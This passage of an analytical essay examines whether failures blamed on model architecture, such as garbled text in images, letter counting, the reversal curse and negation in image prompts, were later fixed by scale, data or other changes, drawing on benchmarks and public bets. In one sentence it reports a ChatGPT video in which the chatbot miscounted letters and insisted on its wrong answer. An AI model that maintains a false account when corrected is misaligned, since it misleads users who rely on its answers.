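The most plausible account is that large language models, curated data and architecture each contributed in a different way. Large language models made direct letter input unnecessary for English, using computation that the image developers mostly did not have to supply themselves. Curated data then removed most of the remaining errors and nearly all of the gap for common Chinese characters. Architecture was decisive where a component discarded the requested text, as T5 does with Chinese, and elsewhere it mainly affected how much training a model needed. The claim about language models is the least certain, because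 nobody has trained a modern generator on the same data once with an old encoder and once with a new one.

### What a matched experiment would need

An experiment could separate these causes by varying each one independently. Researchers would train generators with and without direct letter input, with and without an autoencoder, and on ordinary or curated data. Training every combination at four model sizes would take 32 runs. The two text encoders should have the same pre-training, which Liu and colleagues could not arrange in 2022, and the two datasets should contain the same number of images.

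The 32 runs would cost about $4.25 million, which is manageable. This assumes that each of the largest runs costs about $400,000, the Boogu team's estimate of the theoretical cost of training its base model, and that each run at a smaller size costs a quarter as much as one at the next size up.

The tests would have to exclude prompt rewriting and use the first picture from each model, with no selection among candidates. They should report errors separately for common words, rare words and long passages. With four sizes per design, the researchers could calculate scale equivalents directly instead of taking them from unrelated models.

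The experiment would be much more informative if the researchers added rare Chinese characters to the training data exactly 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 times and measured how many appearances each size of model needs to draw a character correctly. If the threshold falls from 300 to 30 as the models grow, scale can substitute for data. If it stays near 300, developers will have to supply the examples however large their models become. The Boogu threshold comes from a single design with a 10-billion-parameter image network, so it can't show which of these is true.

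### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The safest forecast in June 2022 was that generators with subword tokenizers would soon write short English signs correctly most of the time, and it was right. But a forecast based on parameter counts would have greatly overestimated the size required. The invented error rates used earlier for Parti implied that reaching a 5% error rate would take between 90 billion and 2.7 trillion parameters. Models with 8 to 20 billion parameters now handle much longer texts, because the data, training objectives and language models have all improved since then.

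Liu and colleagues were right that letter input would remove most misspellings at a fixed scale, and their PaLM results correctly suggested that a sufficiently capable character-blind encoder could do without it. They also predicted that fixing the remaining errors would require changes to the image network. That forecast is harder to score, because Glyph-ByT5's results counted against it but developers later changed the image network anyway. A forecast that names a component also needs to specify a target error rate and a budget, because otherwise almost any outcome will seem to fit it.

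Caution about long passages was justified for about four years and still is for open models, but the best commercial models now get nearly all the facts on a page right. The suspicion that models rendered non-Latin scripts poorly mainly because they had too few training examples has held up well, except where the text encoder, such as T5, can't represent the script.

One of the best clues from 2022 came from the hobbyist nostalgebraist, who had trained a small generator on 407,000 synthetic pictures of text on plain backgrounds. The Qwen-Image Technical Report later described using the same technique on a far larger scale and called it the "most straightforward and effective method" for teaching a model to draw characters. But the debate in 2022 was mostly about tokenizers and model size, and a forecaster would have had little reason to give nostalgebraist's pictures much weight.

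## 2022 to 2026: language models that could not count the letters in a word

Many chatbots answered two when users asked how many r's are in "strawberry". The usual explanation was tokenization, which researchers had also blamed for garbled signs. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reproduces a well-known list in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy blames tokenization for language models' trouble with spelling words, reversing strings and doing simple arithmetic. According to *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025), tokenizers typically cut "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". The model receives a number for each piece, and that number doesn't indicate how many r's the piece contains.

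Letter counting is a useful second test of this diagnosis. Image developers often changed several components at once, but chatbot developers kept the suspected component, the subword tokenizer, throughout. Something else must therefore have reduced the failure.

### How a model learns letters it never receives

Liu and colleagues only listed possible sources of spelling knowledge in 2022, but Kaushal and Mahowald tested some in *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022). They noticed that a model can receive the same word as many different sequences of tokens. After a space, "dictionary" is a single token for GPT models, but without the space it becomes "d" and "ictionary". The plural can become "diction" and "aries", and a misspelling "d", "icion" and "ary". They estimated that a long word appears in more than 200 such forms in a large text collection. A model could learn separately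 that each form means the same thing, but learning the letters would let it connect all of them.

To test this, they trained simple word vectors on text in which they had split some words into tokens in unusual ways. They then tested the vectors with the kind of letter classifier that Sato and Sasano later used, on which guessing scores about 50 out of 100. The vectors scored 63 with the standard splits and 66 when 5% of words were split unusually. This small gain disappeared when half the words were split unusually, probably because the model then saw each token too rarely.

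A word's grammatical role also helps predict its letters. About 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do. Classifiers given only grammatical information scored 52 to 61. With vectors from GPT-J, a 2021 language model, the reported score was 94, but Sato and Sasano later noticed that this figure applies only to the letter z. They measured 88% across the alphabet, and 84% after removing the clue that longer tokens contain more letters. The smaller GPT-2 scored 76%.

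Itzhak and Levy had tried the harder task of recovering whole spellings. They succeeded for about a third of English words, but for only 16% to 18% after they removed related words from the training set, so that "dogs" could no longer help with "dog". With random vectors, the success rate was zero.

Itzhak and Levy also tried teaching a model the spellings before ordinary training. After 1,000 of about 16,000 training steps, its error at predicting missing words was practically the same as that of a model that hadn't been taught them. Apparently, either the task needs little spelling or the model soon learns what it needs. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), however, reports that letter information in the token vectors improved results on standard benchmarks at every model size tested. The results may differ because Itzhak and Levy supplied the letters only at the start,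 so later training could overwrite them.

### A late and sudden start

*The Strawberry Problem* measured when models learn the letters in words during training. It trained small models on 19 artificial tasks, 12 of which involve letters, such as deleting every r from a sentence. The words were random strings, each with its own token, so a model could learn their spelling only from examples that split words into single letters.

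Accuracy stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly. The table gives the training step at which accuracy on the letter tasks first passed 0.5%, for a vocabulary of 8,192 four-letter tokens. The last column is for models with an extra module of about 1 million parameters that gives the model access to the letters in each token.

| Parameters in the main network | Tokens only | With letter module |
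|---|---|---|
| 10 million | over 750,000 | 77,000 |
| 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 |

The plain 150-million-parameter model started learning about as early as the 10-million-parameter model with the module, so the module's scale equivalent was about 15. It may be higher for real text, because the plain model never started learning on sentences from Wikipedia.

Vocabulary size mattered too. Doubling it delayed the plain models by a factor of about 1.4, close to the square root of 2 that the researchers' theory predicts. If the same rule held for chatbots, going from the 32,000 tokens of LLaMA 2 to the 256,000 of Gemma 3 would delay letter knowledge by a factor of 2.8. Developers often enlarge the vocabulary along with the model, so part of what people call scaling works against spelling. (These models are thousands of times smaller than a chatbot, so the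 exact factors may not carry over.)

### Knowing letters, counting them and editing them

A model can spell a word and still miscount its letters, so PaLM's near-perfect spelling in 2022 did not mean that letter counting would soon be solved. Researchers who tested spelling and counting separately got very different results for the two skills.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, distinguished the letters a model stores with a word from those available when it answers. They tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model the same words in a sentence without a question and in a question, such as one about the last letter. They then used a simple classifier to try to recover that letter from the model's internal vectors, either at the word or at the point where the answer should begin.

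The classifier's accuracy grew reliably with model size only at the answer position, and there only in the later layers. In the smallest model, the classifier identified the last letter less accurately from the answer position (26 points above a baseline) than from the word (31 points). In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, it was more accurate from the answer position (43 points) than from the word (34 points). Within this range of sizes, larger models mainly got better at making letters available for an answer, though the experiment doesn't show how they do it.

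*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on counting tasks using strings of 4 to 10 characters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them.

| Model | How often a letter occurs | Its first position | Its last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 72 | 21 | 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62 | 34 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81 | 54 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 79 | 29 | 21 |
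| GPT-4o | 89 | 65 | 63 |

Mistral-7B counted letters more accurately than a model ten times its size, but this may be partly due to guessing. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small Gemma and Qwen models usually answer "1" regardless of the word, which is often right for short words. Mistral's accuracy also fell steeply as the true count rose.

Uzan and Pinter's main finding was that the number of tokens in a word had almost no relation to counting errors (an average correlation of −0.05), which does not fit the tokenizer explanation well. The true count (−0.31) and the length of the word (−0.21) correlated more strongly. But when a model had to locate a letter, accuracy fell as the token containing it got longer. The tokenizer therefore seems to cause more trouble with locating letters than with counting them.

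A test of newer open models suggests that the tokenizer plays a larger role. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked models to count the characters in English words and in random strings of the same lengths. Across all the benchmark's tasks, accuracy differed significantly between the two kinds of text in 25 cases, and random strings were easier in 23 of them. Word length can't explain the gap, since the lengths matched. Tokenizers split random strings into smaller pieces, about 1.9 characters each compared with 3.2 for English, so the model receives something closer to single letters.

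Editing requires the model to find letters, change them and put the result back together. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3. The scores are percentages of exactly correct answers.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Qwen-2.5-32B | Same, trained on R1's output |
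|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the keystrokes that produce a text | 86 | 95 | 90 | 99 | 13 | 42 |
| Work out a text from keystrokes, including deletions | 0 | 94 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Convert a DNA, RNA or protein sequence | 77 | 85 | 32 | 97 | 0 | 2 |
| Find diagonal lines on a game board drawn in characters | 30 | 81 | 34 | 94 | 35 | 27 |

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 could spell out most texts but could not reconstruct any of them from keystrokes. A forecaster who had tested only spelling would have missed this failure.

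### Why spelling the word out helps

To answer the strawberry question immediately, a model must recover in one pass through its layers that, of the tokens in the word, "st" contains no r, "raw" one and "berry" two, and then add these numbers. Ordinary text gives it little practice at storing letter counts for tokens.

If the model first writes "s t r a w b e r r y", each letter becomes a separate token that later steps can use directly. The model can then keep a running count: s 0, t 0, r 1, a 1, w 1, b 1, e 1, r 2, r 3, y 3. Each step only requires reading one letter and adding one or zero. The tokenizer no longer affects the count once the model has spelled the word correctly, which large models can mostly do. Theorems about transformers also show that writing intermediate steps lets them solve problems they can't solve in a single pass.

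To count a letter in a word, a model needs both to spell the word out and to keep a running count. In an example from *State Stream Transformer (SST)*, a model spelled S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y correctly but kept no running count, and answered that the word has two r's instead of three.

Reasoning uses many tokens. On the keystroke tasks, DeepSeek-R1 used about 100 times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-5 used 46 times as many as GPT-4. Hou and colleagues also found that cutting the reasoning allowance of OpenAI's o4-mini sharply reduced its accuracy. But more reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model did best on biological sequences with about 2,000 tokens of reasoning and did worse with more. Larni and colleagues found that turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes from 95% to 89%.

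Errors also compound over long texts, as they do in generated images. In SyntaxBench's hardest task, models had to extract the text between two numbered character positions in a document, and the English documents averaged 2,128 characters. A model with a 99.9% chance of getting each step right would get through that many characters without a mistake only 12% of the time. The best model completed the task correctly in 6.75% of cases.

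### Which repairs count as scale

The failure shrank in four ways, and only one of them was scale alone. The cleanest evidence for the effect of scale comes from three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, none of which used reasoning. With four examples in the prompt, the 2-billion-parameter model gave the correct length of a string 70% of the time, the 9-billion model 88%, and the 27-billion model 96%. Attributing the improvement to scale assumes that Alibaba trained all three on the same mix of data. Finding the length of a string is also a slightly different task from counting one letter.

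A fix made with targeted data can be very narrow. On April 28, 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that the chatbot could finally count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) reports that users promptly asked about "cranberry", which also has three, and ChatGPT answered one. When TechRadar tried the question with GPT-5.5, it answered two. These answers suggest that OpenAI had fixed the response to the famous question more than the ability to count letters, although a few chats can't establish an error rate. As late as September, Landymore's *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (2026) described a video of ChatGPT miscounting the e's in a word and insisting on its answer.

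Step-by-step reasoning changes the objective, because developers train reasoning models with rewards for correct final answers. It also uses more computation to answer, but C in the definition of a scale-bound failure covers only training compute. Still, its success seems to depend on scale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94% on the keystroke puzzle, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output scored 0%.

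Code execution adds a conventional program that works on characters. The model writes a line such as "strawberry".count("r"), and the program returns 3. This is the most reliable method for long texts, as long as the model runs code when it needs to and copies the text correctly.

So nobody has shown that letter counting is scale-bound in the strict sense. But the claim that the tokenizer had to be removed was wrong for short words, because GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 handle harder letter tasks with ordinary tokens.

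### Models that read bytes

Some researchers removed the tokenizer anyway. The obstacle was compute, because a network that processes every byte separately runs about four times as often on English text as one that processes tokens.

*Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by grouping bytes into patches of varying length. The boundaries depend on the entropy of the next byte, −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b), where p(b) is the estimated probability of byte b. After "strawb" the next letter is nearly certain, so the entropy is close to zero and the patch can continue. At the start of a new word many letters are possible, so a new patch is more likely to begin. The large network runs once per patch. If patches average eight bytes instead of four, it runs half as often and can be about twice as large for the same amount of computation.

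Pagnoni and colleagues trained byte-level models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to 4 trillion bytes, and compared them with tokenized models at equal training compute. The byte-level models matched the tokenized ones in general performance and were more robust to unusual input. At fixed inference compute, they also improved faster with scale. So reading bytes no longer carries a large penalty, at least up to that size.

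Hou and colleagues note, though, that even models of this kind still struggle with letter tasks. ByT5 had spelled almost perfectly in 2022, but direct access to letters supplies only the first of the three skills. A less drastic option is to keep the tokenizer but randomly vary how it splits text during training, much as Kaushal and Mahowald had done with word vectors. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026) report in *StochasTok* that language models trained this way capture much more detail about spelling.

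### Numbers

Tokenizers affect arithmetic in a similar way. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers from the left into tokens of up to three digits. In 9876 + 543, the model therefore receives 9876 as 987 and 6, and 543 as a single token. Although 987 and 543 are both three-digit tokens, 987 here stands for 9,870. *IGC* (2025) points out that with such grouping, as in Llama 3.1, the place value of a digit depends on how long the number is, which makes it harder to learn.

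*Tokenization counts* (2024) tested writing numbers with commas, as in 9,876. The commas force the tokenizer to group digits from the right, so that the groups in two numbers line up by place value. This greatly improved addition in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without retraining. The models could already do much of the arithmetic, but the tokenizer's fixed way of splitting digits had hidden this.

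## 2020 to 2026: what became of other failures blamed on architecture

Text rendering and letter counting both improved a great deal while developers kept the tokenizer that people had blamed. But these two failures are a biased sample, since people still discuss them partly because they turned out this way. A list of failures written before anyone knew the outcomes gives a fairer record. Yu and colleagues published such a list for their image generator, Parti, in June 2022.

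### Parti's list of failures, four years later

Parti could reliably draw up to seven objects of one kind. For "ten red apples", the eight highest-ranked images in one batch contained 8, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 11 and 6 apples. It almost always failed when a prompt gave counts for two kinds of object. It often placed objects correctly above or below each other, but its choice between left and right was usually random. When asked for a plate with "no bananas on it", it drew a plate with bananas. Colours leaked from one object to another, so that a statue in a yellow shirt also got a yellow crown. Parti also left out details as prompts got longer.

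Yu and colleagues didn't blame these failures on Parti's architecture, so their list shows what tends to happen to failures, but not how often people are right to blame architecture.

Most of the failures on the list have faded on tests as hard as those of 2022. *DraCo* (2025) reports that SD-XL, a generator from 2023, scored 0.39 on GenEval for counting, 0.15 for position and 0.23 for giving each object its own colour. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that overall GenEval scores rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent models. Some of the remaining errors are mistakes by the scoring program. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 images that GenEval's program had marked wrong and rated 190 of them correct.

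Results differ on harder prompts. In *LogicVal*, Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama (2026) asked models for scenes of three to nine cubes, spheres and cylinders that obey stated rules. People recorded every object in every image, and a logic program checked the rules. The table gives the percentage of images that obeyed the rules and had the right total number of objects. Google markets Gemini 3 Pro Image as Nano Banana Pro.

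| Rule in the prompt | Gemini 3 Pro Image | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, shape, material or region of single objects | 91–98 | 72–75 |
| How many objects fit a description | 87 | 58 |
| How two such counts compare | 100 | 40 |
| Every cube has a sphere behind it, and similar | 67 | 20 |
| Only red objects are to the right of others, and similar | 53 | 30 |
| Three rules at once | 48 | 20 |
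| Six rules at once | 20 | 0 |

Attributes now mostly stay with the right object, at least in Gemini's pictures. Counting accuracy varies by model. When Abraham and colleagues stopped requiring the right total, GPT-Image-2's success on single rules rose from 58% to 83%, while Gemini's rose only from 85% to 89%. So GPT-Image-2's most common mistake was drawing the wrong number of blocks, and the numbers involved overlap the range Parti could manage in 2022. The comparison with Parti is unfair to GPT-Image-2, which ran at its low-quality setting and got one attempt per prompt, whereas Parti's images were the best of a batch and contained one kind of object.

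Omissions and slips still build up as a prompt gets longer. If Gemini's errors were independent, an 85% success rate on one rule would fall to 61% on three and 38% on six. The actual figures are lower, perhaps partly because a prompt with six different kinds of rule nearly always includes a hard one.

A better text encoder doesn't seem to be enough to get the direction of a relation right. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) describes a method that constrains where each object goes. Removing the constraint substantially lowered scores for spatial relations, even on Sana, a generator with a strong text encoder.

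Image models can now reverse the usual roles in a scene, at least sometimes. Parti had great difficulty putting a horse on top of an astronaut. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. Willison (2026) shows only one image, which establishes that the model can do this but not how often it succeeds.

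### Negation, where better models can do worse

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested negation in eleven configurations of open-weight generators by comparing prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". An image for the second prompt counts as correct only if it contains a cup and the cup isn't red. Average success on colour across the eleven configurations fell from 85% for the positive prompts to 31% for the negated ones.

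The next table shows four of the models, with scores averaged over colours, materials and spatial relations.

| Generator | One positive statement | One negated statement |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36 | 44 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55 | 55 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 76 | 43 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 73 | 29 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022 and is by far the weakest of the four at drawing what a prompt asks for, yet it beats both FLUX.2 models on negation. The likely reason is that all of them tend to ignore the "non-". A generator that reliably paints a red cup when it reads "red" will reliably fail, and one that often gets colours wrong will sometimes pass by accident. Progress at following prompts can therefore make this failure worse. (Elfatairy and colleagues point out that their test can't separate understanding from luck, because they had no control prompts that leave out the colour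 altogether.)

Elfatairy and colleagues also replaced the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one trained to recognise negated captions, but the model's overall score rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two runs used different guidance settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder. Still, the result led them to expect training on examples of negation to help more than a new encoder, which would make the failure data-bound.

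No commercial models were tested. Gemini scored at least 91% on LogicVal's rules about single objects, which include negations such as "No object is sphere", so the best commercial models probably handle simple negations much better than the open models do.

### When another program does the planning

Hu and colleagues tested current models on 801 prompts chosen to be hard, such as one for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. An image passes only if it meets every hard requirement. Nano Banana Pro passed 24% of the time and OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-2.5 passed 15%. OpenAI's first model in the series passed 5%, so the series has improved, though these rates don't measure performance on ordinary prompts.

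GPT-Image-2.5's pass rate rose from 15% to 33% when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, with no change to the image generator. On prompts that require a calculation, it rose from 7% to 56%. For example, a rewriter can work out which faces a set of dice should show, so the generator only has to draw them. Rewriting didn't help on three-dimensional and spatial prompts, where the rate fell from 18% to 13%. So some failures that look like limits of the image network come from a lack of planning, which a developer can supply from outside, but others have a different cause.

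Language models that wrote a program to draw the picture did even better. GPT-6 Astra passed 41% of the time overall. It also passed 41% of the time on prompts about quantities and precise measurements, compared with 17% for Nano Banana Pro, but its pictures were less attractive. Yu and colleagues had noted the same tradeoff in 2022, citing WordsEye, a 2001 system that built scenes from explicit 3D models. WordsEye could handle counting, negation and positions precisely long before neural networks could draw simple objects convincingly.

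### Scott Alexander's bet

The best-documented public forecast about such failures began when Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked DALL-E 2 for stained-glass scenes and got muddled ones. In June 2022, he predicted in *My Bet* that a somewhat better language model would solve most of these problems, and that they would go away within months. A commenter called Vitor replied that composing a scene correctly requires an internal world model, and that truly solving the problem might take human-level AI.

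*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* recounts Alexander's $100 bet on five image prompts, such as an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick. Alexander would win if, by June 1, 2025, the best available model got at least three of the scenes right in every detail, with ten attempts at each.

| Date | Model | Scenes right | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
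| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 (Alexander claimed 3) | Edwin Chen's data-labelling team |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Edwin Chen |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Gwern Branwen, the agreed judge |

Allowing ten attempts per prompt makes a model look more reliable than it is, as picking the best of 16 images did for Parti. But GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try, so the extra attempts didn't change the result.

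Alexander was right about the outcome, and Vitor's claim that it would take something close to human-level AI looks wrong. Alexander's account of how it would happen was less accurate. In 2022 he expected OpenAI to release a DALL-E 3 within a year or two that was much bigger but otherwise basically the same, and that could solve all of these problems. The real DALL-E 3 was trained on new machine-written captions and got two of the five scenes right. The generator that won the bet was autoregressive, and its size is unknown. The bet therefore settled whether the failure would go away by a certain date, but not whether size was the reason.

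Other forecasters were overconfident about the timing. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 people collectively gave a 90% chance that Chen would declare the bet won by the end of 2023. He didn't, partly because the marking was strict and DALL-E 3 kept getting a detail wrong in each of three of the five scenes, such as the key in the raven's mouth.

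### What Gary Marcus conceded and what he didn't

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had argued since 2020 that learning from the statistics of text wasn't giving models real comprehension. His *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* agrees that Alexander won the bet but denies that this shows image models have mastered composition. The prompts had been public for three years, so a developer could have trained on them or on close variants. GPT-4o also failed four times in a row on a new scene that included a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear.

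GPT-4o also failed on Alexander's own harder prompt, which asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. He thinks the model is like a person who hears a long list once and has to draw it from memory, and that planning the picture in parts would fix the problem. The gains from rewriting prompts in GenOlympiad fit that idea fairly well, except for those on spatial prompts.

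The two had a similar exchange about language. In January 2020 Marcus published simple prompts that GPT-2 got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. Later that year he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis did the same for GPT-3. In June 2022 Alexander tried fifteen of these prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. It got five to seven of the nine GPT-2 failures right, depending on how strict the marking is, and about four and a half of the six GPT-3 failures. The post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 answered all fifteen correctly in 2023. Commenters worried that the examples were in its training data by then. One of them reworded a couple and GPT-4 did just as well, which is some reassurance but far too small a test to rule the problem out. Alexander had also chosen which of Marcus's examples to quote.

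The disagreement between Marcus and Alexander is easy to exaggerate. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objects that he never said GPT's failures prove that purely statistical AI is a dead end. He offered to bet that, given a day with GPT-4, he and Davis would find many new failures of reasoning. Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, declined because he expected the same. Alexander's forecast that particular failures would disappear came true, as did Marcus's that new ones would remain easy to find.

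Marcus expects people to still find new counterexamples easily in late 2027, and he blames limits built into large language models. The results of LogicVal and GenOlympiad suggest that he is on course to be right about the counterexamples, but his explanation is harder to assess. On GenOlympiad's prompts, a language model that writes drawing programs beat every image generator, which seems to count against it. However, a program with explicit coordinates is the kind of help that someone who distrusts pure pattern-matching would recommend.

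### Word-in-Context: a suspected design flaw

One failure in language models had a much more specific diagnosis. In the Word-in-Context test, a model reads two sentences that share a word and must decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. Guessing scores 50%. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 48.6% with one example in the prompt and 55.3% with several.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, suggests that the cause may be that GPT-3 processes text in only one direction. When it processes "bank" in the first sentence, it can't yet use the second, while a bidirectional model can compare the sentences both ways. The paper recommends training a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size as a promising next step.

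*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's PaLM, a one-directional model, scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute. Performance jumped between the 62-billion and 540-billion versions, which share the same basic design. Wei and colleagues cite this result to warn that flat performance across smaller models may not be a permanent limit. Any forecast based on smaller models faces this problem.

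Parameter count alone doesn't explain the result. Megatron-Turing NLG, another one-directional model, has 530 billion parameters, almost as many as PaLM. According to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), it scored only 51.3% with one example and 58.5% with several. Some difference in PaLM's training must have mattered, perhaps the amount or mix of text.

The original suspicion was still reasonable. The same comparison lists a version of T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, at 77.9% after training on the task. That training gives it a big advantage, so reading direction can't explain the whole gap. PaLM's result shows that a one-directional model can do better than guessing, which the diagnosis had ruled out, but it doesn't show that scale can get such a model to 75%. Reading in both directions may still be a more efficient way to do the task.

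### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Negation in images is a hint that better models can do worse at some things. In 2022, Ian McKenzie and colleagues launched the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find such cases among language models. They invited the public to submit tasks on which bigger models perform worse, tested the submissions on several families of models, and chose 11 winners from the 99 entries.

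*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) describes most of the winning tasks as cases of memorised text, distracting alternatives or misleading correlations. In one, models had to give a famous saying with an unusual last word. Larger models had memorised the saying better, so they were more likely to give the normal ending. Another task added "not" to multiple-choice questions, a negation much like the one in the non-red cup example.

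Jason Wei and three co-authors then ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, up to its largest size. Four tasks kept getting worse, but on six the decline reversed and performance improved again at the largest size. Wei and his co-authors suggested that each of those six contains an easier distractor task. A medium-sized model is just good enough to do the distractor, while a larger one can ignore it. If something similar happens with image generators, negation could get worse for a while and then recover, but nobody has trained one design at enough sizes to find out.

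In the newest study, Hakim gave 1,485 ordinary test questions on mathematics, science, reading and common sense to 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. On 115 questions (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion, by 28 percentage points on average. The large models tended to write long answers that led them into mistakes. In a follow-up with seven models, asking for brief answers raised the large models' accuracy on these questions by 26 points and cut the gap from 44 points to 15. The large models then came out ahead on the mathematics questions and one of the two science sets.

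Hakim picked the 115 questions because small models did better on them. Small models will beat large ones on some questions in any big enough set, so chance must account for some of the gap. The effect of brevity is harder to dismiss, though it didn't appear on the reading questions. If the effect is real, adding one sentence to the prompt fixed most of a failure that seemed to come from scale.

### The reversal curse

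In September 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a failure that more parameters did not seem to fix. They fine-tuned language models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". The models could identify Hawthorne from his name, but when asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", they gave his name no more probability than a random one. A model that learns "A is B" doesn't automatically learn "B is A", and they found this in every model size and family they tried. GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

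The usual training objective helps explain this. The model is trained to predict what comes after "Uriah Hawthorne is", but not to predict "Uriah Hawthorne" from the title of his piece unless some text puts them in that order. But models have little trouble reasoning in either direction when both facts are in the prompt.

In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues at Meta made models much better at reversed questions by changing the training data, while keeping the network and its next-word objective the same. They trained the models on ordinary text together with a reversed copy in which names stayed intact. Web text often states well-known facts in both orders, and a chatbot can also look things up, so it is hard to tell from everyday use whether the underlying weakness persists.

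### The record so far

The table puts these cases beside the two from earlier. The outcomes refer to the best models with published results.

| Failure | Diagnosis and date | Outcome | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled short English signs | Subword tokenizer, 2022 | Rare by 2026 | Data, training and language models, but not subwords |
| Miscounted letters in short words | Subword tokenizer, by 2024 | Much reduced by 2026 | Scale, reasoning and code, but not subwords |
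| Word-in-Context at chance | One-directional reading, 2020 | Above chance in 2022 | More training compute, same direction |
| Marcus's prompts | Learning from text statistics, 2020 | All fifteen right in 2023 | A newer model, details undisclosed |
| Alexander's five scenes | No internal world model, 2022 | All right in 2025 | An autoregressive generator, details undisclosed |
| Reversal curse | Left-to-right training, 2023 | Much reduced in experiments, 2024 | Reversed copies of the text |
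| Inverse Scaling Prize tasks | No common one | Six of 11 reversed | More scale |
| Counting past seven | None, 2022 | Better, unreliable for large numbers | Undisclosed |
| Left and right | None, 2022 | Better, unreliable for whole groups | Undisclosed |
| Negation in images | None, 2022 | Still poor in open models | Little |
| Leaking attributes | None, 2022 | Mostly gone for simple objects | Undisclosed |
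| Omitted details | None, 2022 | Appears only in longer prompts | Undisclosed |

People blamed each of the first six failures on a structural cause while the failures were still current. In four cases, the failure shrank greatly, or models at least met the original standard, even though they kept the blamed feature. Alexander's scenes might be a fifth case, but it is hard to check whether GPT-4o has an internal world model. For the reversal curse, by contrast, the fix directly addressed the cause that researchers had named.

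A reasonable starting estimate is therefore that a blamed component turns out to be dispensable in roughly two out of three cases. This estimate rests on only six cases, so even if they were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly all. Scale alone must fix failures less often than that. Only Word-in-Context and the six reversed prize tasks come close to being examples, and in every other case developers also changed the data, the training or the way the model produces an answer.

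The cases aren't a random sample, either. People argue about failures that are easy to demonstrate, and developers have a reason to fix failures that get wide publicity. The cases also overlap, since PaLM appears in two rows and OpenAI's models in several. The claim of "no internal world model" is so vague that almost any result could fit it, and the suggestion about GPT-3's reading direction was tentative.

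The standard for calling a failure fixed also changes. Image models have clearly improved since 2022 at drawing ten red apples, but they mostly fail when asked for 23 dice that add up to 131. A better record would take every limitation that developers listed in a given month, set an error rate and a deadline for each, and score all of them at the deadline, including the forgotten ones.

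## 2022 to 2026: forecasting from smaller models

To forecast how a large model will perform, developers usually first train small models at four or five sizes, keeping the design, data mix and objective fixed. They fit a curve to the error at each size and extend it to larger models. If the curve drops below the target error rate T within the compute budget B, the failure is scale-bound. If it levels off above T, scale alone won't be enough. This method can sort failures in advance only if the small models' results are enough to estimate where the curve levels off.

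### Fitting a curve with a floor

Researchers have the most experience with forecasting a language model's loss. This is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The standard formula is

L(N, M) = L₀ + a/N^α + b/M^β

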